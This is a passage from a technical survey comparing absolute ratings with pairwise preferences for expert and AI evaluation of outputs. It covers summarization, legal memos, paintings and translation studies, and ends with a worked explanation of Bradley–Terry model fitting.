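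Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure for ratings, is different again:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The expected disagreement depends on how widely the ratings are spread. Suppose two experts rate 100 summaries. Both give 90 of them a 7, and on each of the other ten, one expert gives a 7 and the other a 6. They agree exactly 90 percent of the time, yet alpha is about −0.05, because two people who gave 6s that rarely would agree about as often by chance. Alpha also falls if one expert consistently rates a point lower than the other, although this doesn't change how either ranks two outputs. When ratings cover many prompts, experts also get credit for recognizing which prompts drew better responses, as Landesberg's AI judge did.

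A fair test of whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings has people judge the same outputs in both ways and applies the same measure to both. Comparing the 77 percent that Stiennon and colleagues reported with an alpha of 0.5 from some study of ratings therefore would not show that comparisons are more reliable.

### Ratings against rankings in summarization

Summarization researchers were slower than AI developers to move away from ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarization system and had people evaluate it. Ratings appeared in 32 of them, pairwise comparisons in 10 and rankings in 9.

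*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of such ratings. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 16 systems on 100 news articles, using a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In the first round, the experts' alpha was only 0.41. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which the experts could see each other's ratings and rechecked any that differed from a colleague's by more than two points.

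Some of the rise in alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 probably came from correcting mistakes. But the experts reconsidered only their largest disagreements and could see the other ratings as they did so, so agreement was likely to rise whether or not the new ratings were more accurate. Fabbri and colleagues recognized that this could pull ratings toward the average and encouraged the experts to stay critical. Because the 0.71 was measured after the experts had seen each other's ratings, 0.41 is the better guide to how closely three new experts working alone would agree.

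The crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49, higher than the experts in their first round, yet their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. They tended to give a summary similar ratings on all four qualities, as if they were rating their general impression of it. One summary with factual errors received 2.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.4 from the crowd. Most systems averaged above 4.6 for consistency and fluency, and this narrow range limits how high a correlation can be. Even so, the crowd's higher alpha did not show that its ratings could replace the experts'.

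Steen and Markert compared ratings with rankings. Sixty crowd workers rated summaries on a seven-point scale for each of two qualities, coherence and freedom from repetition. In parallel studies, workers ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst, without ties. They calculated alpha for both methods, treating ratings as ordered categories. They also measured split-half reliability by dividing the judgments into two halves with no annotators or articles in common and correlating the systems' average scores between the halves.

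| Quality and method | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but less reliable for repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and received a 7, so annotators often had to rank them at random, and they complained about this.

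The averages were stable even though people disagreed about individual summaries, because each system's score drew on 300 judgments, enough for most random errors to cancel. Either method is therefore good enough for finding which system writes the most coherent summaries. Steen and Markert advise collecting only one judgment per summary and covering more summaries, because this ranks systems more reliably for the same money. But an overseer judges individual outputs. To check its verdict on a particular memo, researchers need a dependable judgment of that memo, and with an alpha of 0.2 or 0.4, one person's judgment isn't enough.

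*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with best-worst scaling, in which people pick only the best and the worst from a set. Crowd workers judged how faithful four systems' summaries were to 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail, which has summaries of about three sentences, and XSum, which has one-sentence summaries.

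| Method | CNN/DailyMail alpha | CNN/DailyMail split-half | XSum alpha | XSum split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point rating | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was far more reliable than five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, it was slightly better by alpha and slightly worse by split-half reliability. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much summary quality varied in each. The CNN/DailyMail summaries were mostly accurate, and raters gave many of them a 4 or a 5. XSum summaries varied much more in quality, so raters used more of the scale and differed less in which part of it they used.

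Ratings were more reliable on a ten-point scale than on a five-point scale for both datasets, and on XSum they were also more reliable than ordinary best-worst scaling, so some of the five-point ratings' unreliability came from having too few steps. In the most reliable method by alpha, annotators picked the best and worst summaries and rated how far apart they were on a three-point scale. Annotators evidently had useful information about the size of the difference, which is lost when they only pick the best and worst.

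The two studies seem to conflict. Ratings clustered near the top of the scale for both repetition and factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail, but making annotators choose between summaries lowered reliability for repetition and raised it for factual consistency. The most likely explanation is that the top-rated summaries were equally free of repetition, which left annotators no real differences to rank, but varied slightly in accuracy, which annotators could notice when comparing summaries but couldn't express on a five-point scale. Best-worst scaling also let annotators leave the middle two summaries unranked, whereas Steen and Markert's annotators had to put all five in order. A researcher who finds that most experts' ratings are 6s and 7s therefore can't assume that comparisons would help, because that depends on whether the experts see differences too small to express on the scale.

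### Both signals on the same responses

In the HelpSteer2-Preference project, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the ratings and preferences they had collected for the same responses. A reward model is an automated overseer, so this experiment shows what such an overseer can learn from each kind of judgment.

Annotators rated the strength of each preference, from "slightly better" to "much better". They could not call a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid. Agreement on these preferences was moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22 percent of pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings in the original dataset had a kappa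 of 0.791.

The cleaning removed disagreement by design and discarded many of the close pairs on which people naturally differ, so the gap between 0.878 and 0.791 does not show that preferences are more reliable. Such cleaning makes sense for training data, but researchers who cleaned an expert reference this way would test overseers only on the easier part of their job.

The team tested its reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to give the better of two responses the higher score.

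| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

With this many tasks, the standard error of a single score is roughly half a point, so ratings and weighted preferences performed about equally well. That is a good result for ratings, since RewardBench tests only comparisons. Preferences that left out strength did worse. The combination did best, and a further adjustment to the model's weights raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the annotations.

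In early experiments, preferences calculated from differences in ratings were worse training data than preferences that annotators had stated. This fits the finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings. However, the model trained on ratings gave scores with a fixed meaning, from 0 for not helpful to 4 for perfectly helpful, so a developer could use it to reject every response below a cutoff. The best model trained with preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which were meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

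All of these results come from one base model and one pool of annotators. Annotators also rated the responses just before stating their preferences, so the two measures were not independent. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) noted that judging outputs side by side had still not been systematically compared with judging them one at a time. Its annotators mark errors in one translation, mark errors in two translations shown together, or pick the better of two. This design separates the effect of seeing outputs together from the effect of being asked to choose between them, which most earlier studies had mixed. The distinction matters because people who rate outputs side by side can compare them without being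 asked to. SummEval's raters, for instance, saw summaries of the same article in groups of five, so even their absolute ratings may have been partly relative.

Newer studies with matched designs favor comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts judge paintings by both rating and comparison, and comparisons did better on all four of its overall measures. Comparisons also had a higher Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings agree, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and attribute. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for color. The study's explanation is that comparisons help most where the written criteria are vague. By the same reasoning, they would help more in judging a legal memo's persuasiveness than in judging the accuracy of its citations.

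*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted each person's ratings into comparisons so that percentage agreement could be calculated for both ratings and stated preferences. If a participant had rated one caption 4 and another 2, the researchers counted this as a preference for the first. The eight participants agreed more on the stated preferences than on the converted ratings. The conversion leaves out pairs with equal ratings, which are probably the closest in quality, so it should have raised the measured agreement for ratings. With only eight participants, the result needs to be repeated in a larger study.

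Absolute ratings from crowd workers are still noisy. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated how well 900 AI responses supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. The average alpha between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.320. The AI judge o3 had an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' mean, so it agreed with the group more than a typical worker did. The study had no pairwise condition, so it does not show whether pairwise comparisons would have been more consistent.

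Across the direct tests, comparisons have an advantage when outputs differ slightly and the criteria are hard to put into words. Ratings remain reliable when quality varies widely, when the scale has enough steps, or when many outputs are truly equal. Most participants were crowd workers judging short texts, and the recent study with experts was about paintings. Higher agreement may also reflect a shared bias. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for lawyers' preferences over their rubric scores, but part of it was associated with the length of the outputs.

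## Expert studies that collected both kinds of judgment

Expert judgments are reliable if repeating them gives similar results, and valid if they reflect quality. A reference needs some reliability, because judgments that vary at random cannot reflect quality. But reliable judgments can still be invalid, as they would be if lawyers all preferred longer memos regardless of quality. Reliability is much easier to measure, because testing validity requires a standard independent of the experts' judgments.

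Three recent studies collected absolute and pairwise judgments from the same pool of experts. Only the study of legal work compared those judgments with a predetermined standard.

| Study | Experts | Absolute judgment | Pairwise judgment | Mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | Rubric score | Preference, no ties | Validity |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | 15 specialists in Chinese painting | Rating from 1 to 5 | Preference, ties allowed | Reliability |
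| *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* | Professional translators, 8 for Chinese to English and 10 for English to German | Penalty points for errors | Preference, ties allowed | Reliability |

### Legal memos with a planned order of quality

Yang and colleagues released JudgmentBench in May 2026 and later revised it. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor and drafting questions for prospective jurors. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 answers for each task at each level.

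A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring levels, it preferred the higher-level answer in 69 of 100 pairs from the top two levels and 67 of 100 from the bottom two. The levels probably overlap, so even a perfect judge might sometimes prefer a "good" answer to an "excellent" one.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years in practice. Eleven volunteered through the pro bono programs of the two large US firms where they worked, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared the three possible pairs. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same answers. This kept rubric scores from influencing preferences, a problem in the HelpSteer2 data, but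 it also means the study can't measure how often one lawyer's score and preference would conflict.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

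For the rubric column, the researchers derived each comparison from one lawyer's scores for two answers and counted equal scores as half right. The 95 percent interval for the gap between the two methods is 0.494 to 1.021 for the rank correlations and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for individual comparisons. Preferences therefore did better on both measures, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the measure.

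Whether comparing answers saves time depends on how many there are. Three answers make three pairs, so a lawyer needs about 6 minutes to compare them all and 14 minutes to score them with the rubric. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take about 86 minutes to compare, while scoring the ten answers would take about 47 minutes. Comparisons stay quick for larger sets only if researchers leave out most of the pairs.

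### How pooling widens the gap

The 1,530 preferences cover three pairs of levels in each of 30 tasks, which comes to 17 preferences per pair and task. Suppose each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of 17 is right when at least nine are right, which has probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(17, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 9 to 17.

The majority is right 93 percent of the time at p = 0.669 but only 64 percent at p = 0.542, so a 13-point gap in individual accuracy becomes a 29-point gap in majority accuracy.

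The actual results are close to this. Yang and colleagues pooled preferences by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each task, and pooled rubric scores by averaging them. Averaged over the three pairs of levels, pooled preferences gave the intended order in 91 percent of tasks and pooled rubric scores in 57 percent. The gap is larger when measured by rank correlation. With only three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighboring levels cuts it from 1 to 0.5.

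Pooling expert judgments helps only when individual judgments tend to be correct. If lawyers prefer the better answer slightly more than half the time, pooling enough of their preferences will put the answers in the right order. Pooled rubric scores converge on the average score the rubric produces, so adding more lawyers won't help if the rubric gives no credit for the qualities that separate two answers.

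Each lawyer drew from 50 versions of each answer, so the 17 preferences in a group nearly always concerned different pairs of texts. The pooled figure of 0.908 therefore shows that the "excellent" instructions tended to produce work that lawyers liked better. It does not measure how well a single lawyer judges or how any particular memo ranks. A researcher who scores an overseer against one lawyer's verdict on one pair is using a reference that matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time. Pooling would improve that reference only if several experts judged the same pair, and pooling would not remove any bias they shared.

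The design also left little evidence on reliability. In 206 cases, different lawyers scored the same answer with the rubric, and their agreement was moderate (0.442). Only three pairs of answers were compared more than once for preferences. When two lawyers compared different answers from the same two levels of the same task, they favored the same level 55.3 percent of the time. This is about the rate expected from independent judges who are each right 66.9 percent of the time (55.7 percent). JudgmentBench is therefore evidence that preferences track the intended order better than rubric scores do, but not that lawyers agree more when they state preferences.

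### Did lawyers prefer better memos or longer ones?

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer answer would have scored far above the lawyers. Agreement with the intended order therefore does little to distinguish a good judge from one who prefers longer answers. Claude Opus 4.8, one of eight AI judges in the study, matched the intended order in 89.0 percent of its preferences. It may have judged the legal work better than the lawyers did, or length may have influenced it more.

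To measure the effect of length, the researchers asked twelve of the lawyers to judge 300 new pairs. Each pair contained an "excellent" answer that the lawyer had compared before and a new answer written to the same lower standard as the earlier alternative. The earlier alternative had been shorter than the excellent answer, and the new one was longer by about the same amount. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

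A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L.

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points, and their average gives Q = 7.0 points. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for this share is wide, from roughly 44 to 94 percent.

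The model implies a win rate of 57.0 percent if the two answers had been equally long. A majority of 17 such judgments would then be right about 72 percent of the time instead of 93, which is still above chance but much less impressive. It is unclear how preferences would compare with rubric scores, because nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubric. The 54.2 percent for rubric scores comes from the original answers, where longer answers could also have earned more points by covering more items.

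Some of the 66 percent may reflect real differences in quality. A longer memo can contain more useful analysis, and asking for a much longer "intermediate" answer may have produced a better one. In the original data, the size of the length gap made little difference, as lawyers chose the intended winner in 64.0 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 percent of pairs with the largest. They may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

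Differences by experience also cast doubt on the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice preferred the higher level 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for those with at least twenty years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either senior lawyers were less impressed by length, or their idea of a good memo differed from the one in the prompts. An overseer that matched the intended order perfectly would then be applying a standard that the most experienced lawyers did not fully share.

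### What the rubric missed

On any single criterion that awarded points, two answers from different levels received the same score about three-quarters of the time. "Excellent" answers scored higher than "intermediate" ones in 14.1 percent of all comparisons and lower in 10.5 percent. If a checklist awards points for mentioning a deadline in a memo, a careful discussion and a passing reference receive equal credit.

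*SoK* (Nagl, October 2026), a survey of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking work. Nagl points out that JudgmentBench's instructions moved all six dimensions up or down together. Students and lawyers more often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to record this. JudgmentBench also used rubrics that nobody had validated against graded answers. A preference alone gives the writer no reasons and no grade that would stay the same in a different group of answers.

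Nagl also cites a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student answers from four US law exams. GPT-5's scores tracked the professors' grades well when it used the professors' rubrics, and comparing answers in pairs with the same rubrics did no better. This only partly conflicts with JudgmentBench, because professors' grades probably follow their own rubrics and so favor rubric scoring. JudgmentBench's intended order came from general instructions about quality, which the rubrics did not have to reflect.

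The revised JudgmentBench paper answers some of these objections. In five randomly chosen rubrics, 67 of 84 items corresponded to one of the six dimensions, though mostly to completeness. The rubrics therefore measured related qualities, but they may have given little weight to judgment or nuance. The team also had Claude write answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of these answers, and its preferences matched the intended order 58 percent of the time, against 45 percent for its rubric scores. This 13-point gap was close to the gap on comparable pairs from the original set. No lawyers judged the mixed answers, so this result covers only one AI judge.

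When an AI applies the rubric, penalties partly explain why it often fails to rank excellent answers above intermediate ones. GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers more positive points than the intermediate ones, 10.3 against 9.4 on average, but also deducted more, 3.0 against 1.9. Without the deductions, its average scores ranked excellent above intermediate in 83 percent of tasks instead of 37 percent. A longer memo has more room for mistakes, so the deductions may be another effect of length. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores raised the figure only from 57 to 63 percent, which leaves most of the failure unexplained.

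JudgmentBench also never asked lawyers for an overall rating, so its rubric scores' poor results don't show that an overall rating from 1 to 7 would do equally badly. Legal experts can give overall grades fairly consistently. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grade and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

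### Rating and comparing the same paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* provides a closer test of ratings, though on art rather than professional documents. Its dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds. Five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception, and overall quality.

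The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality. They could consult reference paintings that illustrated the levels. After two days' rest, they compared paintings in pairs. Each specialist judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in a category and could call a tie. The researchers collected 3,750 ratings and 45,900 preferences in total.

To make the two kinds of judgment comparable, the researchers turned each specialist's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings. For preferences, they used Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players from wins and losses. Agreement among the specialists, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for the rankings from preferences and 0.697 for those from ratings. The average rank correlation between two specialists was 0.739 for preferences and 0.621 for ratings.

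The specialists used the rating scale very differently. One specialist's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent, depending on the specialist. Differences in severity don't affect Kendall's W, but a specialist who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many paintings tied, which lowers agreement between rankings.

The preference rankings also drew on many more judgments. Each specialist rated a painting's overall quality once but compared it with about 24 others, which alone should make the preference rankings less noisy.

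The researchers ran two checks to see whether this explained the difference. The more convincing one compared single judgments by inferring a preference from each specialist's two ratings of a pair, with equal ratings counted as a tie. All five specialists agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when they stated preferences, but on only 28.7 percent when preferences were inferred from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.373 for stated preferences and 0.306 for inferred ones. Preferences therefore kept an advantage even without the benefit of larger numbers. But a five-point scale forces many ties, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap, as it did for summaries of news articles.

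The other check used the same number of specialists for both methods. One specialist's preference ranking correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, against 0.791 for ratings. The imbalance remains, because that specialist made about 24 comparisons per painting but gave it only one rating.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of the specialists' time and the ratings about 7. By the Spearman-Brown formula, roughly nine specialists giving ratings would rank the paintings as reliably as five making comparisons, if the additional specialists resembled the first five. At the study's pace, nine people could rate a category in about 4 hours of combined work, while the five spent about 36 hours comparing it. Researchers could also have used fewer pairs, since in a trial with an AI model's judgments, rankings had nearly stopped improving well before 612 pairs. For these paintings, preferences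 were more reliable per judgment and per expert, but probably not per hour. The lawyers' times instead favor preferences, because working through a rubric for one memo took longer than choosing between two, and each task had only three pairs.

These figures all concern reliability, but one further test comes closer to measuring validity. After discussion, experts sorted paintings into high, medium and low overall quality. For sets of one painting from each group, rankings based on preferences matched this order 92 percent of the time and rankings based on ratings 86 percent. Because the groups also came from expert opinion, the test shows how well individual judgments match a considered group view, which could itself be mistaken. The specialists also always made the comparisons after the ratings, when they knew the paintings better.

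### Placing the preferences on a five-point scale

The preferences could rank the paintings but not show whether the best one deserved a 5 or a 3, so the PPAINT researchers took that information from the ratings. For each quality within each category, they looked for six paintings to serve as anchors, two at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4. They chose the paintings on which the five specialists' ratings differed least. Some groups had too few suitable paintings, so the number of anchors ranged from three to six.

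The calculation gives every painting an Elo rating of 1500 to start with. Each comparison then moves the two paintings' ratings up or down, by more when the result is surprising. After every pass through the comparisons, the procedure pulls each anchor 15 percent of the way back toward a target:

q ← q + 0.15 × (target − q).

The targets for neighboring levels are 400 Elo points apart. The comparisons determine where the other paintings fall, while the anchors keep the whole set from drifting or stretching. A curve then converts each Elo rating into a score between 1 and 5:

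score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)).

The researchers chose a and b so that the anchors' scores would be close to their original ratings. If anchors rated 2, 3 and 4 settled at 1100, 1500 and 1900, a painting at 1700 would score 3.5 and one at 2300 would score 4.6. The curve flattens toward the ends, so no painting can score above 5 however many comparisons it wins.

As a check, they repeated the work with a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points. The anchors mainly affected the scores and hardly changed the order. Without them, the two methods still ranked the paintings almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999, but their scores differed by 0.282 points.

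The agreement between the two methods shows that the result depends little on the choice of formula, but the scores could still be wrong because both methods used the same preferences and anchors. If all five specialists rated a point too harshly, the anchors and every fused score would be a point too low. With so few anchors, chance agreement among the five specialists could also distort the scores. Each category had its own panel, so comparing a landscape's score with a figure painting's assumes that both panels meant the same thing by a 3.

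The researchers used the fused scores to judge an AI model that they had trained to rate paintings. Its rank correlation was 0.709 with the fused scores and 0.621 with the specialists' average ratings. The average ratings may be noisier, which could explain the gap. The model had also learned from scores that the team derived from AI preferences by a similar procedure, which may have brought it closer to the fused scores. The choice of reference changed the correlations of the original model and three retrained versions but not their order.

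### Marking errors in one translation or two

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for professional translators to judge translations of short news passages. They marked errors in one translation, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better and whether it was much better, with the option of calling them about the same. Comparing the three makes it possible to tell whether comparisons help because experts see two outputs together or because they choose between them. When marking errors, the translators labeled each one by type and severity. A major error usually takes off 5 points and a minor one 1 point.

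The same three translators judged each passage in all three conditions. The researchers converted every result into a verdict that one translation was better or the two were tied, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation shown | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, two shown side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
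| Stating a preference, two shown side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that the side-by-side methods did not raise it significantly among these experts. The differences that did appear suggest that seeing both translations helped more than choosing between them. For English to German, stating a preference produced almost the same agreement as marking errors in one translation, while marking errors in two produced clearly higher agreement. The researchers suggest that marking errors makes the reasons for a decision explicit, whereas a preference alone leaves each translator to weigh accuracy against style. The lawyers' rubric also divided quality into parts, but without the same benefit. A list of error types may capture most of what matters in a translated news passage but much less of what matters in a legal memo.

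Seeing both translations had a larger effect on consistency. When the same wording with the same possible error appears in two translations, a translator should mark it in both. For translations from Chinese, translators did this 26.8 percent of the time when they saw the two separately and 67.5 percent when they saw them together. For translations into German, consistency rose from 45.1 to 78.7 percent. This makes a comparison fairer, because translators are less likely to penalize only one system for an error that both made. But a translator can be consistently wrong, so this too is evidence only of reliability.

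Consistency improved even between translations that had not appeared together, from 26.8 to 46.9 percent for Chinese to English and from 45.6 to 63.5 percent for English to German. Judging translations side by side may have made the translators' standards more precise. Timing could also explain the improvement, because the team collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023 for a different purpose and the rest in 2024, when the translators had more practice and had already seen the passages.

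In the study, GPT-4's German translations received similar absolute scores whichever of two other systems' translations appeared beside them. Their averages, adjusted for how severely each translator scored, were −0.29 and −0.31. This evidence comes from only one system, but it suggests that experts can give absolute scores while looking at two outputs together, without a weak translation making the other look better. If so, researchers could keep an acceptance threshold and still benefit from a direct comparison.

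The researchers estimated that stating preferences cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. Preferences worked nearly as well for deciding which of two systems was better overall. All three methods ranked the same system higher in nine of ten pairs, and the preference result for the remaining pair was not statistically significant.

The choice of method mattered much more for individual passages. Preferences and one-at-a-time error scores agreed, counting ties, only about 55 percent of the time. Translators who saw the translations side by side also marked more major accuracy errors in those from Chinese. When the researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found that the one-at-a-time method had left many of these errors unmarked. Side-by-side marking may therefore be more valid as well as more reliable. But the study had no independent list of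 real errors to check the marks against, so it cannot show which method was right where they disagreed.

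## Turning comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model

When experts compare outputs in pairs, they produce a table of wins and losses that researchers must turn into a ranking. Counting wins works if every output faces the same opponents equally often, but it overrates an output that faced weak ones. Yang and colleagues' study and the Chinese painting study both used a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of the opponents. It gives each output a latent score, a number inferred from its wins and losses.

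### From noisy perception to a probability

The model builds on Thurstone's idea that an output's perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value, s. If these random errors are independent and follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation σ for every output, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / 1.41σ).

Inverting the formula converts a win rate into a difference in quality. An output that wins 76 percent of the time is about one σ better than its opponent.

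The assumption of equal σ matters because, without it, equal win rates can correspond to unequal gaps in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described three specimens in which B beats A 71 percent of the time and C beats B 71 percent of the time. Judges' impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as their impressions of B. The gap in quality between B and C is then one and a half times the gap between A and B. Similarly, an unconventional memo that divides experts could have a large advantage in average quality but only a modest win rate.

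The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The probability that an output's perceived quality falls below x is now exp(−e^(s − x)). To find how often A beats B, take each value x that A might have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B falls below it, and integrate:

P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(s_A − x) exp(−e^(s_A − x)) exp(−e^(s_B − x)) dx = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

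Dividing by the probability that B wins and taking logarithms gives the usual form of the model:

log[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give an interpretation of the model that suits a panel of experts. Each annotator would always give the same answer about a given pair, and the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. Under this interpretation, a principled disagreement about what makes a good memo counts as noise.

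Using the Bradley–Terry model does not require assuming Gumbel errors. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews several other justifications for it and adds that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model by an explicit measure.

### Predicting a comparison nobody has made

Suppose experts prefer memo A to memo B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B, with a logarithm of 1.39, and 7 to 3 for B over C, with a logarithm of 0.85. Since log-odds are differences between scores, they add up along the chain:

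s_A − s_C = (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) = 1.39 + 0.85 ≈ 2.23.

A log-odds of 2.23 means odds of about 9.3 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 90 percent of the time. Thurstone's version with normal errors predicts 91 percent, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

If experts then compare A with C and prefer A in 9 of 10 cases, all three results are compatible with one score per memo. They aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers look for the scores that make the whole set of results most likely. With strengths π = e^s and w_ij for the number of times i beat j, the likelihood is

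L = Π [π_i / (π_i + π_j)]^(w_ij), multiplied over all ordered pairs.

There is no general formula for the maximum, but Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a simple procedure for finding it:

1. Set every strength to 1.
2. Replace the first output's strength with

   π_i = [Σ_j w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / [Σ_j w_ji / (π_i + π_j)].

3. Do the same for each remaining output in turn, always using the newest values of the others.
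4. Divide all the strengths by their geometric mean, which leaves the win probabilities unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms to get the scores.

The formula's numerator adds up an output's wins, with more credit for beating a strong opponent, and the denominator adds up its losses, with a heavier penalty for losing to a weak one. After step 4, an output's strength is its odds of beating an average output.

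In the example, A beats B 8 times and loses to it twice, and beats C 9 times and loses to it once. A's first update is therefore (4 + 4.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 5.67. Two passes through the memos bring the predictions close to their final values.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After one pass | 74.6% | 71.8% | 88.2% |
| After two passes | 80.4% | 69.6% | 90.4% |
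| Final fit | 79.8% | 69.8% | 90.2% |
| Experts' choices | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Ernst Zermelo's 1929 procedure reaches the same answer, but Newman found the new one over a hundred times faster in some cases. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that the faster procedure may never settle if it updates all the strengths at once.

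### When one score per output does not fit

Now suppose that experts prefer A to C in only 6 of 10 comparisons. The first two results still imply that they would prefer A 90 percent of the time, so no set of scores can match all three results. The best fit gives A 67 percent against B, B 57 percent against C, and A 73 percent against C, each 13 points away from the experts' actual rate.

This could still be chance. If the true rate for A against C were 90 percent, A would win 6 or fewer of 10 comparisons only about once in 90 tries. But the 90 percent is estimated from just 20 comparisons. A likelihood-ratio test accounts for all of this uncertainty and gives a p-value of about 0.13. If the experts had compared each pair 100 times and chosen in the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.00001. A small reference can therefore depart far from the model without anyone being able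 to tell.

When the model is wrong, the fitted scores also depend on which pairs the experts judged most often. If they had compared A with C a hundred times instead of ten, and still preferred A 60 percent of the time, the fit would move closer to that result and further from the other two results.

### When the scores exist

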